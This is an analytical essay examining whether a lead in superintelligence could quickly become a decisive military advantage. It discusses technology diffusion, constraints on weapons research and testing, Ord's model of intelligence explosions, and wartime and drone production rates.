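Aschenbrenner assumes that a state that invents better weapons will soon have forces that can use them. Other critics think most of the delay comes between those two steps. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that a technology makes a country powerful by spreading through its economy (diffusion), and that the country that invents it may not gain the most. According to a summary by the Swiss bank UBS, his book draws on three industrial revolutions. Britain, for instance, led early in steam power but later lost its dominance to the United States and Germany.

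In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) apply this idea to war. They study general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, and expect AI to be another. Such a technology keeps improving for decades and has uses almost everywhere, but most of its benefits come only after people change other technologies and their own ways of working to suit it.

### Why electricity took so long

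Manufacturers had dynamos in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on their productivity until the 1920s. A factory owner who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old shafts and belts saved very little energy. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, which required better machine tools and often a new factory layout. According to the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam was also slow, with gains coming only after 1830, because steam-powered industries were at first a small part of the economy.

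Armed forces had similar trouble. A warship's radio is of little use until other ships have radios, crews can operate them, and commanders are willing to run a fleet differently. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899, but Ding and Dafoe report that it took about 15 years to integrate it, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. Even Bradley Fiske, a naval officer and prolific inventor, wrote in 1904 that radio had no military use. Trained people were also scarce. Fiske had proposed a corps of military electricians in 1890, but the country didn't form one until 1898, during the war with Spain.

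Electricity changed war through many smaller improvements, such as searchlights, telephones and central control of a ship's guns, and by letting factories produce far more. It did not produce the death rays that some people in the 1890s expected. Submarines, which have few uses outside war, spread faster. The US Navy introduced the first modern one in 1900, and all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets by 1913.

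### Russia jammed first, but Britain gained more

In 1904, during its war with Japan, Russia jammed the radios of Japanese battleships, the first such attack in combat. Ten years later its army met the Germans at Tannenberg with hardly any modern communications. One of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a few Morse machines. The Russians also lacked the skill to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans learned the Russian marching orders. Russia lost the battle, and the Germans captured 100,000 men.

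Britain, by contrast, used radio very effectively in the same war. It broke German ciphers, tracked submarines by their signals and jammed German listening posts. It also deciphered the Zimmermann telegram, a German diplomatic message whose publication helped bring the United States into the war.

Ding and Dafoe attribute the difference mainly to industry. The Russian military tried hard to adopt electricity. It paid for research, trained scientists and made electric mines so good that Japan sent a delegation to study them in 1877. But Russia had no leading electrical company and few skilled workers, and it imported essential parts such as high-voltage transformers. When war cut off the imports, Russian firms could not make replacements.

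Russia was also poorer than Britain, and its armed forces may have been bad at adopting anything new. To test this, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and the best of them were as good as foreign ones, so general backwardness can't be the whole explanation. The comparison is far from perfect, because building 18 submarines is a much smaller job than equipping a huge army with radios and teaching it to use them, and Russia depended on Germany for some of the engines. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that one case can't establish a general rule.

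The case also implies that a country that falls behind may struggle to catch up. Other political scientists, including Daniel Drezner, had argued that commercial technologies spread quickly and so reduce military gaps. Ding and Dafoe reply that a country can buy a dynamo without putting electricity to wide use, and that countries with strong industries in the new technology pull ahead. If they are right, an American advantage from AI might arrive late but last a long time.

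Paul Scharre (2026), a former Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, sees AI reducing the American advantage instead. He argues that cheap drones and AI let small states and armed groups do far more damage than before, and he calls the conflict with Iran America's first taste of this. His argument and Ding and Dafoe's could both be right, because hurting a stronger army is much easier than matching it, and an enemy can do that with drones it buys, without absorbing AI throughout its own forces.

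### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known version of this argument about AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world, but gradually. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they credit Ding among their influences and describe four stages: developers create a capability, developers turn it into a product, people learn to use the product, and organisations and laws change to suit it. They expect better AI to do little to speed up the last stage, because the obstacles there lie outside the technology. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment, although its drawbacks are obvious.

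Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish access from use. Almost a year after OpenAI added models that reason at length before answering to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a change to the product quickly removed much of the delay. They mention that use of these models rose dramatically once OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan makes the same distinction with a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

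Their original essay doesn't cover military AI, and an army differs from a business in ways that could speed up or slow down adoption. Officers can order soldiers to use a new system, and fear of a rival is a strong incentive to adopt one. But an army in peacetime rarely finds out whether its new methods work.

People with experience in government tend to agree that adoption is the hard part. In interviews for OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), senior national security figures often called it the decisive factor. One of them, former Secretary of the Navy Richard Danzig, said that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on "the assimilation process" rather than the technology. He compared a military that can't assimilate AI to someone with a feast in front of him and his jaw wired shut.

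Yet Danzig also told ChinaTalk, in *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, that the first state to plant hidden flaws in an opponent's software would have "a huge advantage". The two remarks are compatible because a small team of specialists can attack software while the rest of the armed forces carry on as before. Slow adoption is therefore a weaker objection to Aschenbrenner's claim about a lead of months, which relies mainly on hacking, than to his claim about whole armies. The history of the submarine suggests the same about other specialised weapons, since a navy could use a new sensor for finding submarines without first reorganising the army.

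*National security is not international security*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a further objection to "AGI realism", Aschenbrenner's view that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must lead. It argues that even a military that has fully absorbed a technology may not win, because most wars are limited and governments give up when winning would take more sacrifice than they will accept, as the United States did in Afghanistan. But Aschenbrenner is describing a war that would require very little sacrifice from the leader, and the critique accepts that technology would be critical in a total war. In the comments, a reader pointed out that *Homo habilis* could not bring down an F-35 fighter. The reply called this fair for a world in which, among other conditions, superintelligence soon follows AGI and armed forces adopt it exceptionally quickly.

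### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

Much of the delay in Ding and Dafoe's history came from a shortage of skilled people, and Russia's shortage was among the worst. Superintelligence could supply the missing skill, unlike a dynamo, which can't train an electrician or redesign a factory. A state could set some copies of it to invent the complementary technologies, and others to write the manuals, teach each soldier individually or plan the new organisation. If scarce skill caused the delay, superintelligence should shorten it, and past adoption rates would be a poor guide to how fast it would spread.

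The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that the boldest adopters set the pace, so caution in hospitals and courts matters little. It also thinks AI is unusually easy to adopt because people can consult it much as they would a colleague. For example, a lawyer already knows how to give work to a paralegal. Its forecast depends mainly on adoption by the AI companies, the government and the military. The companies are skilled and lightly regulated, and once they had superintelligence they could use it to help cut red tape elsewhere. The group concedes that factories and robots face greater barriers.

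*AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but that this would not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

This reply is strong against the argument from scarce skill but weaker against the argument from reluctance. The US Navy's captains resisted radio because it reduced their power, and more engineers would not have changed that. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI are outside the system, and should be, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. A government may also have good reasons to go slowly. If it can't tell whether a superintelligent system will obey orders, it would be reckless to let that system reorganise the army.

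Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the part of the delay that AI can't shorten. Suppose adoption would normally take *T* years, of which *h* years consist of things AI can't hurry, such as winning over officers or passing laws. If AI does everything else *k* times faster, adoption takes:

*h* + (*T* − *h*) / *k*

The 15 years the US Navy took to adopt radio can serve as an example value of *T*. If all of that time can be sped up tenfold, adoption takes 18 months. If three of the 15 years can't be shortened, it takes 4.2 years, which is longer than even a three-year lead. If only one year can't be shortened, it takes 2.4 years, which fits within a three-year lead but leaves little time to use the advantage.

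The leader might avoid some of the reluctance by building a new force beside the old one. If the new force's drones steered themselves, tank commanders would not have to retrain as drone pilots. Politicians would still have to trust and fund the new force, and someone would have to build it, but nobody would have to persuade a whole officer corps to change its habits. A serious threat can also end resistance quickly. The US Navy completed its shift to radio only under the pressure of the First World War, several acts of Congress and orders from President Wilson.

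### Evidence that would separate the two views

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly, so they say a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view. They admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

Counting users doesn't help much either. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The numbers probably differ because the surveys asked about different things.

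A better measure would be how long an organisation takes to change its work after a capability appears, and whether that time falls as AI improves. Slow adoption at AI companies would strongly support Narayanan and Kapoor, because adoption should be easiest there. For the same reason, fast adoption at those companies would be little evidence about armies. The best evidence of fast military adoption would be a branch that used AI to rewrite its doctrine, retrain its people and beat a conventionally organised force in realistic exercises, all within a year or two. It would also help to know whether each new system needed fewer human engineers and instructors than the last. If AI did more of that work but the delays stayed the same, that would seriously weaken the reply.

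There was little sign of such a change at the start of 2026. In January, The Washington Times (2026) reported on a paper in which two Scale AI executives wrote that language models in national security mainly helped junior staff summarise emails and draft memos. Scale AI sells AI to the military and has an interest in arguing that the military needs more of it, but the use the executives describe resembles that of electric motors in early factories that fitted one and changed nothing else. Pruet and colleagues make the same comparison, and suggest that people may not yet have learned to use the AI they have.

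Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI from the early 2010s, so if it follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s. They note some evidence that newer technologies raise productivity sooner than older ones did. Their estimate also doesn't account for AI that could manage its own adoption. No general-purpose technology has done that yet, so there is no precedent for judging how much difference it would make.

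## Whether automated research could compress decades of weapons development into a few years

However quickly an army can adopt new weapons, someone has to develop them first. Aschenbrenner expects a century of military progress in less than a decade. Even if he is right about the intelligence explosion, he could be wrong about the pace of military progress, because designing a better torpedo is a different kind of work from designing a better AI.

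### The final speed sets the size of the gap

The formula given earlier, gap = *L* × (*s* − 1), assumes that the leader works at a constant multiple of the old pace while its rival continues at the old pace. When the rival gets superintelligence and reaches the same speed as the leader, the gap stops growing. If that speed is ten times the old pace and the lead was two years, the gap stays at 18 years of progress at the old pace. The rival needs 1.8 years to cover that distance, and the leader advances just as far in that time.

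In practice the leader would speed up gradually. Suppose it works at five times the old pace in its first year, ten times in its second and 20 times from then on, and the rival follows the same path one year later. The leader is four years ahead after one year, nine after two and 19 after three, and the gap then stays at 19. The formula still gives the right answer if *s* is the final speed-up factor, since 1 × (20 − 1) is 19. A slow start delays the eventual gap but doesn't change its size. By the time the gap reaches 19 years, the rival has had superintelligence for two years.

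Aschenbrenner estimates that the gap in the Gulf War was 20 to 30 years. To open a gap that large, a state with a two-year lead needs a final speedup factor of 11 to 16, and a state with a three-year lead needs about 8 to 11. Leaving the rival about 130 years behind, with the equivalent of an 1890s brigade, takes a factor of 66 with a two-year lead, far more than the ten or so that Aschenbrenner expects.

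A frightened rival government can also speed up its own research by giving its human engineers more money and fewer rules. If that makes them three times as productive as in peacetime, a two-year lead at ten times the peacetime pace produces a gap of 14 years instead of 18.

### Work that AI can't hurry

Whether weapons research could reach a factor of ten depends on the steps that AI would not speed up. The calculation works the same way as the one for adoption. Let *p* be the share of development time that AI accelerates, and *k* the number of times faster it makes that share. Development as a whole then speeds up by a factor of:

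1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *k*)

| Share AI accelerates (*p*) | Total speed-up if *k* = 10 | Total speed-up if *k* = 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 75% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI accelerates 90% of the work, research as a whole cannot speed up more than tenfold, however fast the AI is, because the other 10% takes as long as before. A 66-fold speedup would require AI to accelerate at least 98.5% of the work.

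Aschenbrenner accepts this reasoning in Situational Awareness. He agrees with economists that automating 80% of the labour people did in 1800 didn't make growth explode, because everyone moved to the remaining 20%, which then limited growth. But he argues that AI research is one small field, which machines could take over completely. That is a reasonable answer for work that people do entirely at computers, but it doesn't apply to weapons until robots can build and test them.

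In his slower scenario for AI research, progress speeds up only about threefold even with more than 90% of the work automated, because people still slow down some of it and a huge organisation of artificial researchers is hard to coordinate.

The formula assumes that every step is necessary and that the steps happen one at a time. A leader could finish sooner than the formula implies by testing one part while designing another, or by skipping a test.

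### How long weapons take now

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits spending for the US Congress. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest weapons programmes and puts the average time to deliver a capability at over 12 years. GAO expects the average to rise, because some programmes are missing intermediate milestones without changing their delivery dates. A state with a two-year lead in superintelligence would have to work six times faster to finish one average programme before its rival got superintelligence too. AI would have to accelerate at least 83% of the work, because the other 17% would take about two years at the current pace.

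We can't infer *p* from the 12-year average, because not all of that time is physically necessary. GAO attributes the delays partly to overly prescriptive requirements and to programmes that begin before their technology is ready. The Pentagon's faster route is meant to take five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology. In June 2026 GAO also reported that the Army had spent eight years and three attempts on an augmented-reality headset for soldiers without achieving an operational capability. Superintelligence might help a good deal with immature technology, which is partly a research problem, but it would help less when officials insist on specifications written years earlier.

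Crash programmes show how much delay a government can remove without AI. The Manhattan Project took about three years from its launch in 1942 to Hiroshima. The US Navy began work on Polaris, its first submarine-launched ballistic missile, at the end of 1956, and the first submarine to carry it went on patrol in November 1960. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that if the Manhattan Project had moved ten times faster, the atomic bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months after the project started.

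These are two famous successes, so they probably make crash programmes look better than they usually are. But they suggest that a government can cut the usual 12 years by two-thirds or more if it wants a weapon badly enough. A rival without superintelligence could do the same, so this saving would not widen the gap.

If AI speeds up design and construction much more than testing, testing can become the main delay. Suppose, for example, that a 12-year programme consists of seven years of design, paperwork and waiting for decisions, three years of building prototypes, and two years of testing. AI does the first part 100 times faster and robots build ten times faster, but the tests take as long as before. The programme now takes about 2.4 years, roughly a fivefold speed-up. Making the AI think infinitely fast would save less than another month. Halving the testing time would save a year and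 raise the total speed-up to almost ninefold. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that officials let AI make their decisions.

### Simulation and fast robots

In a footnote on testing in Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner calls robots doing physical research at ten times human speed the "slow version". He expects superintelligence to do as much research as possible in simulation instead. His examples are AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, and "digital twins", which are detailed computer models of a product or factory.

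AlphaFold is a good example of AI speeding up research. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper by Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), compares it with earlier progress in protein structure prediction. Accuracy on the most complex proteins rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016, and at that rate researchers would not have matched AlphaFold until the 2070s. The paper gives two more examples. An AI weather model runs 45,000 times faster than traditional simulation, a gain that faster computers alone would not have delivered until 2045. AI also identified nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, at a time when researchers were finding about 2,500 a year. Better materials matter for armour, stealth aircraft and hypersonic missiles.

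In each case, though, AI accelerated one step. If simulation takes a tenth of a programme's time, making the simulation 45,000 times faster speeds up the whole programme by only 11%. A computer can predict that a compound is stable, but someone still has to make it and test whether it stops a shell. AlphaFold and the weather model also learned from decades of measurements. Nobody has such records for a new kind of missile, so engineers would have to fly some of the missiles to collect the data.

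Nuclear warheads are probably the best test of Aschenbrenner's answer. After the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, its laboratories came to rely heavily on simulation, which they could check against the results of about a thousand earlier explosions. Yet replacing the most difficult test with a computer has not made warhead programmes quick. Generous and colleagues report that even modest modifications to a warhead typically take a decade. Some of that time presumably goes on manufacturing and on the extreme caution that warheads require, so simulation may still be saving a great deal of time.

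Most American weapons programmes have barely tried what Aschenbrenner describes. GAO found that few had digital twins that fully met its standards, and few were testing a digital prototype of the complete system. This leaves room for easy gains, but there is little experience from which to estimate their size.

Fast robots would shorten some tests much more than others. A navy has to fire many missiles to learn how often they fail, and a state with plenty of robots could build them all at once and fire them in the same week. More robots would not speed up a test of whether the fuel still burns properly after ten years in a launch tube. Engineers can heat the fuel to age it faster, or the government can skip the test and plan to replace the missiles early. Skipping tests is riskier for a disarming strike because it happens only once.

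### A century of research in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse make a fuller case than Aschenbrenner that AI could produce a century of technological progress in ten years. They allow for diminishing returns, since the easiest discoveries come first and researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another. They calculate that total research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold over the decade, or roughly double every year. Because research also needs laboratories and physical experiments, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold. In their conservative scenario, effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI systems can collectively match human researchers, which is a thousand times the requirement. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

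This margin of a thousand times more thought than necessary is enough only if extra thought can replace missing experiments. A project that can't continue without the result of a particular experiment will still run into the limit in the table, however much thought goes into it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress depends on the average field, not the slowest. The world could make a century's worth of progress even if medicine and particle physics did not advance, as long as mathematics, computer science and other fields that rely on simulation advanced fast enough. This is true of technology in general, but a weapon needs progress in the fields it depends on, and a hundred years of mathematics would greatly improve codebreaking while adding little to the range of a missile.

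Their reply about experiments is stronger. When experiments are scarce, it is worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human labour to choosing the most informative ones and analysing the results. Aschenbrenner gives some informal evidence for this in Situational Awareness, where he writes that colleagues at AI laboratories agreed they could cut the computing power used on most projects by a factor of three to ten by avoiding bugs and running only the experiments that would teach them most.

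If weapons engineers could also cut their testing by a factor of three to ten, the two years of tests in the invented example would shrink to between two and a half and eight months. The total speed-up would rise from five times to between 12 and 21 times, enough for a lead of two or three years to produce a gap like the one in the Gulf War. The answer therefore depends heavily on how much testing can be cut, which nobody has measured for weapons. The factor of three to ten is an impression from people who run experiments on computers, where a failed trial uses some electricity and takes a few days.

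AI might also save time that human researchers lose by not knowing one another. Generous and colleagues cite a study of important advances in materials, which found that discovery slowed by more than 50% on average, and by over a decade in some cases, when the people who knew the necessary ideas were connected only through several acquaintances. A single AI system with knowledge of all the relevant fields would not depend on those people meeting.

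### How short a round of research can get

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford studies what limits the speed of self-improving AI research. He concentrates on what he calls the generation time, the time it takes to complete one cycle of AI producing better AI.

Ord describes a simple model from 1985 by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In it, computers double in speed after two years. Artificial researchers running on them then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), at which point the model predicts infinite speed. Ord proves that a model with separate rounds of improvement can produce this result only if the rounds shrink towards zero quickly enough. If they have a minimum length, however short, progress can still be extremely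 fast but never becomes infinite.

Ord thinks there is probably a limit to how short each round of AI improvement can get. An AI system can redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but training a new model takes months, and developing a successor to EUV lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on chips, could take decades. He expects the quickest rounds to stop yielding improvements if nothing else changes. He finds it plausible that progress will accelerate as AI takes over the research, settle at a fast but steady rate of growth when the rounds can't get any shorter, and eventually level off.

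Ord is writing about AI, but weapons also improve through rounds of designing, building, testing and learning from the results. American weapons programmes now take 12 years on average, so the 20 to 30 years of a Gulf War gap is enough for about two in succession. A leader with two years would need to complete roughly one a year to open that gap. To open a gap of 130 years, like that between a modern brigade and one from the 1890s, it would need to complete 11, or one about every two months. Both estimates are rough, because many older programmes took less than 12 years, so the real number of rounds is probably higher, but superintelligence might skip some rounds by working out in advance what it would have learned from building an intermediate weapon.

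Even a short lead could still be dangerous. Ord warns that using AI to build ever better AI would widen the gap between the leading system and one a few months behind, and make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. His argument is about what kind of growth is possible, and growth at a steady rate could still be far faster than any in history.

### What carries over from software to hardware

AI has partly automated AI research already, though Ord calls the cases so far "minor examples". AI systems have found better ways to train neural networks, designed a faster method of multiplying matrices, written code for new systems and run experiments to improve them. A computer can carry out all of this work. Ord points out that much recent progress has come from training AI on tasks where a program can check the answer, and that progress may stall on tasks without such a check.

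Ord is also cautious about the best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon. The research organisation METR bases it on how long a person would need for the tasks an AI can complete. Ord argues that even an infinite time horizon would show only that an AI was perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer task in the test. It would be even less informative about how soon anyone could test a weapon such as a torpedo.

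The cost of checking an idea is probably a better guide to which weapons research AI could speed up than whether the work involves software or hardware. Generous and colleagues compare two ways to find a faster method of factoring large numbers, which would break many codes. A very efficient team of half a dozen experts might produce one promising idea a year, for about a million dollars. AI systems could generate and test a thousand new methods in minutes for a few hundred dollars, so they would be worth using even if each attempt had a tiny chance of success. The paper puts shaped charges (explosives that concentrate their force in one direction) and new ways to identify underwater vehicles in the same class of problem.

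New methods of underwater detection can become harder to test as research advances. A programmer can try one on old sonar recordings in an afternoon, but a navy has to test it at sea to find out whether it works against a quieter submarine or in different waters.

Pruet and colleagues use the same field to illustrate what a tenfold speed-up would mean. They imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster, so that by 2040 the science has advanced as far as it would have in a century at the old pace. The US Navy is building 12 Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last one first went to sea, the science of finding submarines would be 50 years beyond what planners had expected at the end of that submarine's service life. The example is not a forecast, and it assumes the tenfold speed-up without arguing for it. It also describes only scientific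 knowledge, and a working network of sensors would still have to be manufactured and placed in the ocean. Jason Pruet also co-wrote the Los Alamos paper, so the two papers are not independent support for the same worry.

The example does show why a speed-up confined to software could still be dangerous. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, according to Generous and colleagues. A navy could install better software for analysing sonar signals on ships it already has, while a rival whose submarines became easier to find might need a decade to build quieter ones. Unless the rival found an equally quick countermeasure, its submarines would remain easier to find in the meantime.

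If AI sped up some kinds of research much more than others, the technology gap would be uneven. A leader might be decades ahead in codebreaking and signal analysis but only a few years ahead in engines and armour. By contrast, the coalition's lead in 1991 covered many kinds of equipment. In November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no breakthrough made by AI that could undermine American military superiority, but they added that any country that had one would try to keep it secret.

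## Turning new designs into forces at scale

A state that has designed and tested a better weapon still has to make it in quantity and get it to a force that can use it, which armed forces call fielding. Aschenbrenner's claim about billions of drones and thousands of interceptors for every missile is mostly about fielding, because it requires far more weapons than any country has yet managed to field, but not necessarily very exotic ones.

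### From a finished design to a usable force

A new product usually needs a new factory, or at least new machines in an old one. Tesla took eight months from breaking ground in Shanghai to building trial cars. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) use this as a guide to how soon a robot factory could open. They expect six to nine months in China if funding is unlimited and two years or more in most Western countries, though an American company can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. AI could shorten the delay by planning the production line and catching many mistakes in simulation, but somebody would still have to make the precision machines, install them and adjust them until they produced good parts.

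Materials can also hold up production. Most drones have carbon fibre frames, and according to CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War*, manufacturers can't increase carbon fibre output quickly because only a few firms make the aerospace grade. In some cases AI could remove this delay by designing drones that don't need carbon fibre. A small single-use drone can have a plastic frame, though a large aircraft with one would probably lose too much range.

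A shortage of one component can limit production of the whole machine. The number of robots built in a year can't exceed the yearly supply of any part divided by the number each robot needs. The world makes about seven billion cameras a year, so cameras won't limit production of humanoid robots. But it makes only about three million planetary reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's speed into the force to move a limb. At six per robot, that is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nobody else buys any. Denain and Rivière expect propellers, and possibly chips, to limit drone production in the same way. AI might design robots that need fewer gearboxes, but otherwise making more robots will require more gearbox factories.

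Energy supply constrains a drone factory less than the steelworks and chip plants that supply it. Binder (2026) estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that electricity generation would take about four years to double even after AI and robots could do all the work. Better engineering can shorten that time, but power stations are large and a country needs many of them.

Assembling humanoid robots takes surprisingly few people. Denain and Rivière estimate that making ten million a year, about 600 times 2025 output, would take 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas. About 40,000 workers would build the factories, and 40,000 to 120,000 would run them. Most of the jobs require no advanced skills, and AI could make up for much of any shortage of engineers.

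Next, the armed forces have to accept the weapon. Ukraine's defence ministry approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment in the first eight months of 2026, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). That is more than six a day, so a government in a hurry can evidently skip most of the usual paperwork. But Ukraine soon finds out at the front whether a drone works, while a country at peace would have to test its drones against an imitation of the enemy's defences.

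AI helps most with training. According to Scharre, many Ukrainian drones can already steer themselves for the last few hundred metres if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. A drone that steered itself the whole way would need no trained pilot, though officers would still have to learn to command thousands of drones at once. AI helps much less with transport. Small drones have a short range, so ships or aircraft must carry them close to their targets, and a cargo ship takes weeks to cross the Pacific however well AI plans the voyage.

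### How fast production has grown before

The United States built roughly 2,000 military aircraft in 1939 and roughly 96,000 in 1944, so output doubled about every 11 months. Denain and Rivière compare the growth of several industries before and after a sudden rise in demand. The last column of the table below converts these growth rates into doubling times.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
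|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0× | 4.65× | 5 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 6 months |
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 8 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 13 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0× | 1.7× | 16 months |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 30 months |

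FPV (first-person view) drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers using live video from an onboard camera. Synthetic rubber production, which started from almost nothing, grew fastest in the table. Even with huge government spending and wartime urgency, the United States took four years to build that industry.

Denain and Rivière conclude that a surge in demand typically multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. World drone output has lately doubled about every 33 months, and a surge of that size would cut the doubling time to between 10 and 16 months. They assume that human engineers and managers stay in charge, so the estimate applies to what a government could do without superintelligence.

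### Drone production in 2026

Drone production grew much faster in Ukraine than FPV drone production did worldwide, rising from thousands a year to millions in about four years. If "thousands" means 5,000, reaching four million took nearly ten doublings, or about one every five months. ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones* describes how a handful of soldiers began with drones anyone could buy. Manufacturers then used Chinese parts and adopted modular designs that units could reassemble at the front. They improved these designs quickly as soldiers reported what worked.

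Estimates of Ukraine's drone output in 2025 are close to four million, but those for 2026 vary widely. In January the government planned to make more than seven million in 2026 (Online.UA, *Ukraine plans to produce over 7 million drones in 2026*). By July President Zelensky claimed that Ukraine was making drones at a rate of ten million a year and could make 20 million with foreign support (Struck-Feshchenko 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Independent analysts put the total for 2026 at five or six million (TechRadar, *Ukraine says allied billions could unleash the largest drone production*). Zelensky's figure implies that output is doubling every nine months, while the analysts' figures imply a doubling time of between 20 months and three years. The lower estimates are probably safer, since Ukraine is asking its allies to pay for more production and so has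 a reason to advertise its capacity.

Ukraine's commander-in-chief estimates that Russia plans to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026 (Censor.NET, *Russia is rapidly ramping up production of FPV drones*). Ukrainian intelligence says Russia has ordered more than 100,000 drones this year (Katola, 2026, *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them*), but that number presumably covers only larger drones that can strike distant cities.

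Trade figures are the best guide to China's drone production. China exported 4.95 million drones in 2025, up from 3.27 million in 2022, according to *민간 드론 세계 80%, 中 '저고도 경제' 10년내 시장 규모 70조원* (최, 2026), an article from the South Korean agency Newspim. China's register of civil drones also grew by 51% in 2025, or about 1.1 million, to 3.29 million, according to Xinhua's *China's registered UAVs jump 51 pct in 2025* (2026). Together, the exports and new registrations suggest that China makes at least six million drones a year, so TechRadar's figure of about two million looks much too low. Most of these drones are civilian, but the Ukrainian army also began with civilian drones.

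The United States makes far fewer drones. Scharre's *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) contrasts Ukraine's four million drones a year with the 50,000 that the US Army was acquiring. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, begun in 2023, was meant to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly but yielded only hundreds. The Pentagon has since committed over $1 billion to buy 340,000 drones by 2027, at about $3,000 each, and the Army wants at least a million by 2028. But by mid-2026, according to a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, the Pentagon's drone initiative had ordered 22,320 systems and received fewer than 3,000.

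Scharre argues that the United States can't expect a technological advantage in drones, because cheap ones require no special technology. In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces dominated the skies and carried out more than 13,000 strikes. Iran still launched over 4,400 drones and 2,200 missiles at countries in the region, and destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft. Scharre blames the American shortage of drones on an arms industry that has spent decades making small numbers of very expensive weapons. The obvious supplier of cheap drones is DJI, but the Pentagon rightly refuses to depend on a Chinese company. The Pentagon pays more for American models, and even those often contain Chinese components.

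Scharre is writing about rivals with roughly equal technology, so none of this refutes Aschenbrenner. But it is strong evidence that the country with the best AI companies won't necessarily have the most weapons. Superintelligence could quickly design a cheap drone without Chinese parts, but building the factories to make the replacement parts would take longer.

### Robots that build robots

Aschenbrenner and Shulman expect AI to escape these limits through an industrial explosion, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories, so output grows very fast. The research organisation Forethought made the same case in a 2025 essay, *The Industrial Explosion*. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, offers perhaps the most concrete estimate of how fast this growth would be.

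Like Shulman, he thinks a shortage of workers holds growth back. Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and much of the rest goes on replacing worn-out equipment. A $30,000 robot working day and night in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. An economy that can make its own workers can put most of its output into further growth.

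To find the resulting speed, Binder uses American government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. Aluminium smelting, for example, requires certain amounts of ore, electricity and machinery, and each of those requires other inputs. He uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together without any running short of inputs. He finds that output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. If people consumed half of the output instead of reinvesting it, he estimates that doubling would take 20 months.

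Even if robots and chips cost ten times as much, the estimated growth would hardly slow, because they are a small part of total output. Mining is only about 1% of output, so it too could become much more expensive without stopping growth. Oil would run short first, and switching to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

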